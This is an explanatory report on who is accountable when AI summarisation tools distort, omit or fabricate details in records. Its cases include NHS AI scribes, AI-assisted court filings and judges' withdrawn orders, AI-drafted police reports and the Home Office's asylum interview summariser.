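# Who is accountable when an AI system alters the records it restates

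## How a summary can change the record it restates

People now routinely use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to restate what others have said or written. Doctors use them to turn consultations into notes, and lawyers, officials and researchers use them to condense court papers, guidance and interview transcripts. The result is a new text, though most people treat it as a shorter copy of the original. Occasionally a detail differs from the original while the text around it reads normally. Someone then signs the text, files it and relies on it. Who should answer for the difference is an open question in AI governance, and the health service in England has faced it early.

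One NHS patient was told they had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis and some other conditions. The test had found none. Its result read "null demyelination", but an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note or letter, had dropped the word "null". The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reported the case on 31 August 2026, as part of a warning from Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog.

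Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) may describe the same case, without naming the condition. A patient who was also a healthcare professional noticed a misdiagnosis in a summary and pointed it out. Staff eventually corrected it and told the patient it was a typo. The account came from a survey that 44 people chose to answer, and Healthwatch England's *Full Public Committee Papers* (2026) describes the number who had found errors in their records only as "small". The case therefore illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes make more mistakes than clinicians writing their own notes.

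### Distortion, omission and fabrication

The test result in this case is the *source record*, meaning the document, recording or data that the AI system had to restate. The note is a *restatement*, a term that covers summaries, paraphrases, translations and structured notes.

A *distortion* changes the meaning of something in the source record. Another scribe in the Healthwatch warning swapped a prescribed drug for one with a similar name. An *omission* leaves out something the reader needed, such as a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. A *fabrication*, which much of the literature calls a hallucination, adds something the record does not contain. One note falsely recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

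Losing the word "null" counts as a distortion rather than an omission because the sentence that remained meant the opposite of the result. An omission leaves the reader knowing too little, but the remaining sentences are still accurate.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, put these distinctions into logical notation. Let *D* be the source document, *s* one sentence of the summary, and *E* general knowledge of the world. Write *D* ⊨ *s* for "*s* follows from *D*". Then:

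- *s* is supported if *D* ⊨ *s*;
- *s* is contradicting if *D* ⊨ ¬*s*, that is, if the document implies that *s* is false;
- *s* is fabricated if the document implies neither *s* nor its opposite, and adding *E* still does not yield *s*;
- *s* is "out-dependent" if *D* alone does not imply *s*, but *D* and *E* together do.

The demyelination sentence is a plain contradiction. The scheme does not cover omissions, because it examines the summary one sentence at a time and an omission leaves no sentence to examine. Finding an omission requires deciding what the summary should have included. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of hospital discharge instructions, limits the term to missing information that safe and effective care requires. Every summary leaves things out, so some such limit is necessary, and people will disagree about where to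 set it.

All of this concerns *faithfulness*, which means that a restatement matches its source record in meaning, whether or not the record is true. *Factual accuracy* means that a statement is true of the world, whatever the record contains. If the laboratory had mixed up two samples and wrongly reported "null demyelination", a note that repeated the phrase would have been faithful but false. If the test had missed a condition the patient did have, the note that left out "null" would have been true by luck, but still unfaithful.

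Researchers often find summaries that add correct information the source does not state. In *LEMON* (2026), a study of software that monitors model output, an AI judge flagged a correct explanation of DNA replication because it was not in the passage being summarized. Ding and colleagues give a milder example from golf. An article mentioned that Jack Nicklaus had collected his sixth green jacket, and the summary credited him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. The summary is right because the jacket goes to the winner, but only a reader who knows golf can tell.

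Changing what summaries are checked against can reverse a result. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of five models. On one of their five datasets, science news, the human summaries scored below the models' average when checked against the source alone. Their scores recovered when the check included outside knowledge, since human writers often add context on purpose. This is a fair defence of added context in science journalism, but a weak one in a summary of a clinical note or witness statement. Those records serve as evidence of what somebody found or said, so even a true addition misreports them.

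### Retrieving, extracting and generating

Software can show a reader the content of a record in several ways. *Retrieval* finds the stored record and shows it unchanged. The program may open the wrong patient's file or an old version, but it doesn't alter the wording. *Extraction* copies selected sentences from the record. It also keeps the original wording, but it can mislead if it leaves out a sentence that qualifies one it copied.

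In *generation*, by contrast, a language model takes the record as input and writes new text a word or part of a word at a time, picking each piece according to how likely it is to come next, given the record and the text so far. This process does not guarantee that any phrase is copied unchanged. The model has to produce "null" like every other word, and the sentence is just as grammatical without it. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which advises health organisations on adopting scribes, includes a question for buyers about whether the product draws its summary directly from the transcript ("extractive") or combines information into new text ("abstractive").

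An AI system can find the right document and still misreport its content. Ding and colleagues gave each model the whole document, so no search was needed. One article reported that José Aldo was about to defend his featherweight belt for the eighth time, against Conor McGregor, but a summary called it McGregor's eighth defence. In the *LEMON* material, a small open model was given a restaurant's data with outdoor seating marked "False" and wrote that the restaurant offered outdoor seating.

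*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a hospital project in Taiwan whose model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. The team tightened the instructions to forbid new values and required a nurse to confirm every note, but they still judged the remaining risk unacceptable for vital signs. They removed the model from that part of the system and displayed the stored readings directly. They kept it for extracting the main findings from radiology and examination reports, where it seemed more reliable.

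### The forms a distortion takes

The examples in the table below come from three works that offer different kinds of evidence. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted, through three commercial scribes and compared the notes with the transcripts. They counted an error only if a panel of AI models instructed to refute it failed to do so. Two clinicians then checked separate samples of these errors, and one upheld 20 of 21 while the other upheld all 12. The rows from this study show what products on sale wrote. *InFi-Check* (2026) uses sentences that researchers deliberately altered, and *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes traps its researchers designed for financial summaries, so those rows show what specialists expect to go wrong.

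| What changes | Source record | Restatement | Example from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Examination finds swollen, red knees | Patient denies swelling and redness | Fox and colleagues |
| Name or drug | Cetraben, a skin emollient | Cetirizine, an oral antihistamine | Fox and colleagues |
| Number | HbA1c (a blood-sugar measure) of about 7.7 per cent | 7.0 per cent | Fox and colleagues |
| Date | "Last December" | December 2025, which the patient's stated age rules out | Fox and colleagues |
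| Who said it | Clinician asks whether an earlier doctor explained the risks of aspirin | Clinician explained the risks in this consultation | Fox and colleagues |
| Degree of certainty | Film takings "should still reach" $9 billion | Film takings "reached" $9 billion | *InFi-Check* |
| Scope | Use of a digital tool rose 12% among retail clients in one region and quarter | Use rose 12% | *From Tokens to Semantics* |
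| Cause | One event happened; separately, another did | The one event led to the other | *From Tokens to Semantics* |

A summary of a conversation also has to keep track of who said what, because the meaning of a remark depends on the speaker. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in such summaries, treats attributing a remark to the wrong speaker and distorting a speaker's viewpoint as separate errors.

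A reversed negation is plainly wrong once somebody checks. Changes of certainty and scope are harder to spot because most of the words in the restatement are also in the source. Karl Hopkins, a UK public-sector practitioner, worries most about these changes in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*. A summary can smooth over a witness's hesitation, or turn real doubt into confident administrative prose, without getting any fact wrong.

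Readers also can't judge how faithful a summary is by how coherent it is. When Liu and colleagues asked people to score summaries from 1 to 5, human-written summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the humans on coherence.

### From the consultation to the later reader

A scribe's note passes through several stages, which NHS England's guidance sets out as product functions. The product records the conversation and transcribes it. A language model summarises the transcript, often using a template. The product may then draft a referral letter or a letter to the patient, and attach clinical codes. After the clinician reviews and approves the output, it enters the health record, where another doctor or the patient may later read it.

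Each stage takes the output of an earlier one as its source record. If a clinician read the result aloud and the speech recognition missed "null", the note may have accurately restated a transcript that was already wrong. If the transcript was right, the language model dropped the word. The Next Web does not identify the stage where the error occurred. The stage matters because each error would need a different fix, and a different company might have to make it.

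The following terms for the parties involved apply equally to a court or a ministry. The *developer* is the company that builds the model or the product, and a scribe may have more than one. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the tool, here a GP surgery or hospital trust. The *signer* approves and signs the restatement. The *record subject* is the person the record is about, and the *reader* is anyone who later relies on it.

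Hopkins observes that once a summary is in the file, the next reviewer tends to start from it rather than the source. In a London case that Nolan (2025) covered for *Fortune*, a man was invited to diabetic screening because an AI-generated summary wrongly listed him as diabetic. In the Healthwatch account, the patient caught the mistake, but that patient had professional training. The Next Web argues that patients are the people least equipped to know what a note should have contained, and that no link in the chain is obviously responsible.

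### Three things "accountable" can mean

People who demand accountability for a changed record may want an explanation, a correction or compensation.

An organisation can explain the change only if it keeps the source record, the AI system's unedited draft and a record of any human edits. Hopkins argues for preserving the source and the unedited draft, and points out that even a successful correction usually leaves no trace, so an organisation cannot tell a reliable tool from one whose errors careful staff keep correcting.

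NHS England says on its information page about AI scribes that the people who use them must check notes and letters before filing them, and are responsible for keeping the record correct. The patient quoted by Healthwatch did eventually get a correction, but "a typo" hardly explains the change.

Who pays for the harm is a legal matter, and NHS England's guidance calls liability here "complex and largely uncharted", with little case law. According to the guidance, a trust or primary care provider owes its patients a non-delegable duty of care, so it remains responsible even for work it hands over to others. Liability may default to the trust or provider if no other liable party can be established or the supplier lacks sufficient cover, though it can still take legal action against the supplier.

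The duties can therefore fall on different parties for one missing word. A doctor may have to correct the note and a trust to compensate the patient, while only the developer has the technical records that would explain the error. Arguments about who is accountable often go astray because one side means correction and the other means payment. With that ambiguity in view, there are four main answers to the question of who must answer for a changed record:

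- The signer answers for it, because approving a text means adopting its words, whoever or whatever drafted them.
- The deployer answers for it, because it chose the tool, set the conditions under which staff check the output, and owes duties of its own to the people in its records.
- The developer answers for it, because its system wrote the words and it is best placed to change how the system behaves.
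- The reader answers for relying on it, because a restatement is no substitute for the source record and anyone with a serious decision to make should check the original.

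## The view that whoever signs the document answers for it

The person who signs a document has long been accountable for it, whether it is a GP's note, a solicitor's written arguments or a police officer's arrest report. On this view, an AI system is another drafting aid, like a typist or a trainee, and using one does not change the signer's responsibility.

Much of the case for holding the signer accountable rests on what the signer knows. A doctor who has just examined a patient's swollen knees can see at once that a note denying any swelling is wrong. The hospital's managers and the scribe's developer were not in the room and would have to reconstruct what happened. Checking is also easiest at the time of signing. When lawyers file citations without verifying them, opposing counsel, law clerks and judges have to do it instead, and *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson,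 2026) lists several cases in which courts considered those people badly placed to do so.

The signer also has a duty that delegation does not remove. A lawyer who has a junior or a chatbot draft a filing still answers to the court for it, and can lose the licence to practise. In 2023 a Colorado disciplinary judge suspended a lawyer named Crabill for a year and a day, with 90 days to be served. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, Crabill had found the problem in an AI-assisted filing before the hearing, kept quiet and falsely blamed a legal intern.

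Finally, a signature identifies someone the injured person can hold responsible. A patient with a wrong diagnosis on file can complain to the doctor who approved the note, without first working out which part of the software went wrong. If responsibility were divided among the companies involved, each could blame another.

These advantages depend on who signs. American judges are immune from damages claims over their judicial acts, so a litigant harmed by a bad order can have it corrected or reversed, but can't sue the judge for the loss. Many people who sign court papers have no law licence to lose. In October 2026, Vaquill AI counted 1,492 American entries in a public database of court decisions about AI errors, and 885 of them concerned people representing themselves. Of the 587 that involved lawyers, 116 recorded a professional sanction.

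### What lawyers and judges promise when they sign

The basic text in American federal courts is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. As the Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) explained in a letter to the Senate, a lawyer or self-represented party who signs a filing certifies that it has no improper purpose and is supported by existing law or a non-frivolous argument. Judges can sanction signers who fall short. The rule requires signers to believe what they certify after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, but not to guarantee that it is correct.

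Several states are now specifying what that inquiry must cover. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filings to include verification that the authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited" (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). Texas has proposed that signers vouch that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The State Bar of California has proposed a duty to verify that authorities exist and are accurate, but the proposal had not been adopted by October. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) describes both proposals.

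A lawyer who cites a real case for slightly more than it decided has arguably fabricated nothing, so the Texas wording might not cover the error. The phrase "accurately cited" probably would, although a court could read it as applying only to names and page numbers.

Judges are under similar instructions. In interim guidance issued in July 2025, the federal courts recommended independently verifying all AI output and reminded users and those who approve the use of AI that they are accountable for the work. The guidance is advisory, and Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) reports that each of the 94 federal districts sets its own policy. According to the California Courts' *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025), a model policy for the state's courts makes material the responsibility of whoever "uses or authorizes" it.

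The current guidance for England and Wales is the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). The law firm Burges Salmon summarises it as saying that judges are personally responsible for anything produced in their name and must always read the underlying documents themselves. This is stricter than a duty to check the output, because a judge who reads a summary carefully and finds it sensible must still read the documents it summarises. Doughty Street Chambers reports that the guidance also describes lawyers' professional obligation to ensure that what they put before a court is accurate and appropriate.

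Judge Christopher McNall took responsibility for a British tribunal decision he had used AI to help prepare, writing, "I am the decision-maker, and I am responsible for this material." *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025) was a First-tier Tribunal dispute over which documents the tax authority had to disclose in appeals worth about £15 million. McNall decided it without a hearing, on five written submissions and their enclosures, and added a section headed "The use of AI". He had used AI mainly to summarise the documents, and not for legal research. He had treated the summaries as a first draft and was satisfied that they were accurate.

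McNall also explained that the case suited the method because the parties' positions were all on paper and nobody's honesty was in question. These conditions made checking feasible, but many files would not meet them. The decision does not describe how McNall checked the summaries, so the parties had to take his word that he did. They did know that AI had been involved and whose judgement to challenge on appeal.

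### Real sources, wrongly quoted or described

The best-known AI errors in legal filings involve cases that never existed. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York federal judge fined lawyers who had cited several. Anyone who looks for such a case will discover the problem. A filing that misquotes a real case or misstates its holding is closer to the subject of this report, because a search for the citation succeeds.

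Liu and colleagues, in their study of citations, distinguish misquoting a case from misrepresenting what it supports. A "verbatim misquote" is text in quotation marks that the cited judgment does not contain. In *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive* (2025), for example, a plaintiff attributed a quotation about courts' power to punish bad-faith litigation to the Supreme Court's decision in *Chambers v. NASCO*, but the decision does not contain it. "Content misrepresentation" means citing a real case for something it does not support. In *Jakes v. Youngblood* (2025), a lawyer claimed that a Pennsylvania court had stressed that a plaintiff must show the precise content of a defamatory statement, but the cited opinion did not address that point.

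The fullest public count comes from Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, who maintains the database that Vaquill AI used. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented or distorted material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. Demir reports that it held 2,203 matters on 19 October 2026, and that in 933 of them (about 42 per cent) somebody had cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support.

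Most of those filings had other problems too. Among the 50 most recent entries at the end of May 2026, 42 involved something invented, 28 a misrepresented source and 14 a false quotation. Only six contained false quotations or misrepresentations but nothing invented. It seems likelier that courts notice a nonexistent case and then read the rest of the filing more closely than that misdescription seldom happens alone. A brief whose only fault is an overstated holding may well go unnoticed.

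Courts can be severe when they notice false quotations. In *Miller v. Regions Bank*, decided in Alabama in May 2026, a lawyer had used ChatGPT, and the database records four false quotations but no invented cases. The court disqualified the lawyer from the case, barred them from the court for six months and referred them to the bar. A week later, a lawyer in Michigan received a warning for a single false quotation.

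Many of these cases are not strictly failures of restatement. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for supporting authorities often gives it no court judgment to work from, so the model composes the quotation from what it learned in training. A few entries are closer to restatement. For *Future Field Solutions v. Van Norstrand*, a Maryland case from January 2026, Charlotin lists four misrepresented exhibits or submissions, which are documents from a case file rather than published law.

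In the British tax case *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026), arguments filed for the appellant relied on five irrelevant cases, each summarised incorrectly or misleadingly. According to the law firm CMS, the judge found that AI had written the summaries and that nobody had properly checked them. The tribunal criticised the handling of the appeal but let it continue.

*AI at the tax tribunal*, from the Scottish accountancy body ICAS, quotes a tribunal's view that the human who relies on AI "bears the responsibility for the accuracy". The tribunal added that once flaws appear in an AI-assisted document, it treats the rest with great caution, especially if nobody corrects them.

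### The orders that Judges Neals and Wingate withdrew

Two American federal judges became subject to this rule themselves in the summer of 2025. On 30 June Julien Neals, in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later defence lawyers pointed out a series of errors in a letter excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025). The opinion attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them. In three instances it also said that a court had denied a motion to dismiss when the court had granted it. The errors distorted real cases, and the legal news site Above the Law saw no sign of invented ones.

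Henry Wingate's order of 20 July paused a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools. Route Fifty's *Federal judge in Mississippi admits staff used AI to draft inaccurate order* (2025) reports that the order misquoted the law, named parties who were not in the case and cited a case that does not exist. The order also relied on sworn declarations from people who appeared nowhere in the proceedings.

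Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges whether AI was involved. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, violating the law school's policy and that of his chambers, which had until then been verbal. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to synthesise public information on the court's docket, which is restatement in the sense used here. Each judge wrote that an early draft had gone out without the usual review. Neals called this "human error", and Wingate called it "a lapse in human oversight".

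Neither judge blamed the software, which fits the view that people answer for what they issue. But both blamed staff or procedure, and neither wrote whether he had read the draft before it went out under his name. Grassley replied in a floor speech, reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, that a lawyer can't excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal. He said of judges that "the buck stops with them" and that their names go on their orders just as lawyers' names go on filings.

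The judges corrected their orders within days of hearing about the errors, but they were less able to explain how the errors happened. Neither letter traces a particular mistake to its origin, so it remains unclear whether ChatGPT changed "granted" to "denied" or the intern misread something.

The new safeguards follow from each judge's diagnosis. Neals put the ban on generative AI in writing. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft, and has staff print each cited case and attach it to the final version. The printouts are a sensible measure because they put the source in front of the judge when he signs, but they would not have exposed the non-parties or the missing declarations, because those errors concerned the court's own file.

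Grassley also worried about relying on correction after the event. In both cases, well-resourced parties noticed the mistakes and objected. A poor or self-represented litigant might never have noticed them.

### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

A judge or lawyer can usually go back to the source, but a police officer who signs a report is vouching partly for what he or she saw. Software now drafts some of these reports from audio alone. Draft One, launched in 2024 by Axon, an American maker of body cameras and Tasers, transcribes the camera's audio and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a narrative. The officer edits the draft, fills in marked gaps and signs it.

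The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, examined Draft One in *Axon's Draft One Is Designed to Defy Transparency* (2025). In the standard acknowledgement, the officer confirms that they have reviewed the report and made any necessary edits, that they believe it accurately represents their recollection, and that they are willing to testify to it.

An officer who signs a report attests to what they remember, but the model drafted it from only an audio recording. The audio doesn't capture a hand moving towards a waistband unless somebody mentions it, so a draft can match the recording and still mislead readers about the event. The officer was there and is the right person to notice this, but reading a fluent draft first may also shape what they remember.

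In late 2025 police in Heber City, Utah, described a draft in which an officer had turned into a frog, because the software had treated the soundtrack of *The Princess and the Frog*, playing in the background, as part of the incident. Nobody is likely to sign a report with an error that absurd. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, gave a more worrying example in September 2024, when they told police that they would not accept narratives written with AI assistance. They cited an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. These anecdotes don't establish an error rate. Outsiders would have difficulty measuring one, since the Foundation found that Draft One did not keep the original draft, a practice that California has since legislated against.

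The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025) that a police report is often the only official account of an incident, and that it influences decisions on probable cause, detention and plea bargains. Most American criminal cases end in a plea, so the officer may never have to answer questions about the text. If there is a trial, perhaps a year later, the officer may use the report to refresh their memory, and the defence may use it to show that the officer's testimony has changed. An officer confronted with a false sentence at that stage has already sworn to stand by it and, without the first draft, has little means of showing that the software introduced it.

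### The moral crumple zone

That officer's position illustrates the main objection to holding the signer accountable. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can end up taking the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

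One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled a relief valve to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The valve had stuck open, but the operators assumed from the light that it had closed and made the accident worse. They received much of the blame.

A fluent summary can mislead a signer in much the same way. If it wrongly says "the court denied the motion," the signer can discover the error only by checking the cited judgment. The signer did not write the sentence, often did not choose the tool, and may not know which sentence to doubt. How well reviewers catch such changes is an empirical question, but if they often can't, requiring them to sign mostly determines who is blamed.

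The objection is stronger in some settings than in others. The operators at Three Mile Island were dealing with an emergency and could not see the valve directly. A lawyer with a week until the deadline can open the judgment and read it, so the comparison does little to defend one who didn't. Liu and colleagues record that lawyers have pleaded lack of time, but that is a weak excuse for certifying something unread. A doctor who approves thirty notes at the end of a clinic is in a harder position, particularly if the recording is gone and the consultations have begun to blur together in the doctor's memory.

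The strictest version of the duty, found in the English guidance, requires judges to read every underlying document. They should then catch any error in a summary, but they lose much of the time it was supposed to save. An employer that counts on that saving and also requires signers to confirm a full check is asking for two incompatible things, and only the signer risks blame if the check was partial.

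### Whether signing has always meant this

Defenders reply that none of this is new. Senior lawyers have always signed work by juniors, and consultants have signed letters that a secretary typed from a tape. They accepted the risk of errors they had not made because otherwise nobody would have answered for the document. American appeal courts have largely taken this view. In 2026 the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*, and noted that it had considered and declined to adopt a special certification rule for AI. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit gave counsel no credit for using a reputable product, Westlaw's CoCounsel, and warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal suppliers.

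The reply is persuasive about carelessness, which nearly all the court cases involve. Rule 11 also partly answers Elish's objection, because a signer who makes a reasonable inquiry and still misses something has not broken the rule. But then the injured person knows who signed and has no wrongdoing to hold against them. When a reasonable check would miss an error, the traditional meaning of signing may leave the record wrong and the loss with the person it describes.

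The comparison with a junior is also inexact. A supervisor can ask a trainee why a sentence is there, and the trainee will often admit to being unsure. After a year, the supervisor knows roughly which mistakes to expect from that person. An AI supplier can change the model behind a product overnight, and the signer's experience with the old model may then be little help in predicting the new one's mistakes. Neals and the intern's law school could both take action over the intern's conduct, but the only comparable step the judge could take against ChatGPT was to ban it.

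Courts and professional bodies have begun to place duties on law firms and their managers as well as on the lawyer who signs. The American Bar Association, in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), tells managing lawyers to set clear policies on their firm's use of generative AI. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers from practice before it for six months and imposed a two-year certification requirement on their firm. An Oklahoma judge went further in a divorce case, *In re the Marriage of Haddock* (2026), ordering an audit of the firm's knowledge base, the store of material its lawyers work from, in addition to a financial penalty and a referral to the bar.

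## The view that the organisation using the tool answers for it

The Oklahoma audit order covered the firm's working practices as well as the lawyer who had signed. A deployer makes most of the decisions that determine whether a changed detail is caught. It chooses the product, writes the instructions for staff and sets their caseloads. Someone with half an hour for a file can't do an hour's checking. The deployer also benefits from any time the tool saves, so it seems fair that the deployer should answer for the mistakes that come with that saving.

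The deployer also holds the official record and sees many cases at once. If it logs the missing sentences that caseworkers restore, it can learn that its tool often drops sentences of a certain kind, a pattern that a caseworker correcting one summary would not see. Hopkins wants public bodies to record these corrections as near misses and to measure how often staff rewrite or reject a draft. He thinks a supplier cannot carry a public duty and frontline staff should not have to bear the institution's risk personally. He would make senior leaders decide which records AI may help to draft, how much checking is proportionate and when to disclose that AI was used.

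### How the Home Office summarises asylum interviews

Asylum decisions at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, are the clearest test of this view. Applicants explain their case in an interview, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The caseworker who decides the claim may not have conducted the interview, but must judge whether the applicant truly fears persecution and whether it is reasonably likely to happen on return. Small details can affect both judgements. If an applicant describes two visits from the police and a summary mentions only one, a later reference to the second could look like an embellishment.

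The Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS) uses a large language model to write a short summary of the transcript for the caseworker. A companion tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in the applicant's country by summarising Home Office policy notes. Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation, says in *Automating the hostile environment* that the Home Office developed both tools with Methods Analytics. It identifies the underlying model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the department uses through Microsoft's cloud service.

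The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots of ACS in 2024. Caseworkers with the tool logged 334 cases and a comparison group logged 95. Those with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 per cent) faster on average, which implies that each review took about 49 minutes instead of 72. The policy search tool saved another 37 minutes per case in its own pilot. According to EIN's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making*, the department announced in April 2025 that AI could save "up to an hour per case".

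Technical specialists read every ACS summary before any caseworker saw it. They removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The Home Office then compared a sample of decisions from the two groups and found their quality similar. But specialists had passed every summary used in that comparison, so the result can't show that decisions are safe when most summaries reach caseworkers unchecked.

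The department also reported that 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 26 people answered the survey it used, so this was probably six people. Some caseworkers complained that the summary gave no references to the transcript. The designers had left the references out to keep the pilot technically simpler. The evaluation recommended fixing the known limitations before a full rollout and monitoring accuracy afterwards.

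### What happened after the April 2026 rollout

ACS became operational on 27 April 2026. The Open Rights Group spent six months gathering ministers' answers and freedom of information responses about it, and published the results that October in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July and failed 22 per cent at the first review. They reviewed 56 summaries a second time and failed 30, or 15 per cent of the original sample.

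The Group considers both figures significantly higher than the pilot's 9 per cent, but the specialists were applying a different test. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Sam Illingworth, 2026) quotes the department's description of the new test, under which a summary fails if the specialist finds it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores it 2 or below for factual consistency. The form also scores relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. In the pilot, missing information was a ground for removal. The new test is therefore looser on omissions and perhaps stricter on usefulness, so nobody can tell from the percentages whether the tool got worse. Even so, a first-review failure rate of more than one in five is poor for a document that caseworkers use to orient themselves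 in a case.

The sample of 203 summaries was also small. The Group puts it at about 0.3 per cent of the total, but the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced, so this figure relies on an estimate of some 70,000 cases in the period. A random sample of that size is enough to reveal a high failure rate, but too small to show whether the tool does worse for particular nationalities or types of claim. The pilot was also too small to test this.

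The promised savings are hard to find in the department's totals. According to the Group's analysis, the department has made about 42 per cent fewer initial asylum decisions a month on average since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and applicants have waited an average of 29 per cent longer between interview and decision. These figures don't prove that the tool saves nothing, because staffing, policy and the mix of claims all affect them, but they do weaken the department's main reason for accepting the risk.

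### The barristers' case against the department

In March 2026 the Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. They argue chiefly that both tools create new text for the caseworker instead of indexing the existing file. They suggest an index that would list, for instance, the paragraphs in which an applicant describes being tortured because of his sexuality. The caseworker would then still read the applicant's own words, which ACS replaces with a paraphrase.

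The person deciding an asylum claim must by law take everything material into account. The barristers argue that processing a passage with software isn't enough if the caseworker never properly considered it. They accept that the caseworker can use the summary as an aid while still reading the whole source. But if the caseworker relies on a summary that left out a relevant fact, the refusal may be unlawful, even though nothing in the file looks wrong.

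Their next argument concerns the decision to adopt the tools at all. Under what lawyers call the *Tameside* duty, after a 1976 case about a local education authority, a public body must take reasonable steps to inform itself before it decides something. The barristers consider the duty heightened here because a mistake could return someone to persecution. In their view the Home Office should have done the following:

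- measured how often each tool produces inaccurate output;
- tested whether the tools make decisions worse, which means looking at the facts they lose as well as the outcomes;
- assessed the risk of bias;
- considered whether something simpler, such as better-organised policy notes, would save as much time.

The department should keep monitoring all of this after the rollout. No individual caseworker could carry out such an inquiry, which is a good reason to place the duty on the department.

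The barristers also argue that procedural fairness gives applicants a right to know that AI is involved and to see what it wrote. Applicants get the interview transcript and recording, but not the summary. The case for disclosure is strongest with ACS, because applicants know better than anyone what they meant to say.

The opinion is legal advice to a campaigning client, written from public documents before ACS went live. The barristers make several concessions. They do not think using AI in asylum work is unlawful in itself, and they see no sign that caseworkers have handed over their decisions to it. They also doubt that the government's AI Playbook, its guide for departments, binds the Home Office directly as a whole.

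The inquiry argument may be harder to win than the fairness argument. Courts usually let a public body judge how much investigation is enough, and step in only if its choice was unreasonable. The Home Office did run a pilot, and *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the minister then responsible, adds that a Cabinet Office evaluation team had reviewed and agreed the methods. The fairness argument needs no proof about error rates, because it depends on the department not telling applicants, which the department admits.

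### The ministers' reply

The government answers that a human decides every claim. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that caseworkers cannot use ACS to decide a claim and must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding. In reply to a freedom of information request, the Home Office gave the same reason for not informing applicants, saying that the summary is an extra aid and the caseworker still has to review the full transcript.

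Researchers dispute whether that happens. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from the Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, write that caseworkers do not have to verify the AI's output against the source. Both accounts can be true. Staff can be required to read everything without having to compare the summary with the transcript line by line, and someone who reads the summary first may not notice that the transcript differs.

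Illingworth argues that the 23-minute saving exists only to the extent that the summary replaces the record, since the Home Office measured it as time spent reviewing transcripts. This is slightly overstated, because readers who already know the outline of a story can read all of it faster, and caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. But they logged their own times and nobody recorded how they read, so the pilot doesn't show whether they read faster or read less.

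Even if every caseworker reads every page, the reply explains who makes the decision but not who must answer for a false summary. The department could show applicants the summary without changing who decides.

In October 2026 the Group reported that no independent inspection of the tools had taken place and that the Home Office planned no independent audit. That month the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors the department's work in this area, asked the Group for more information about the tools while planning the next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The inspectorate would not confirm which topics it was considering, but it pointed to its finding the year before that one tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied". No court appears to have ruled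 on the tools so far.

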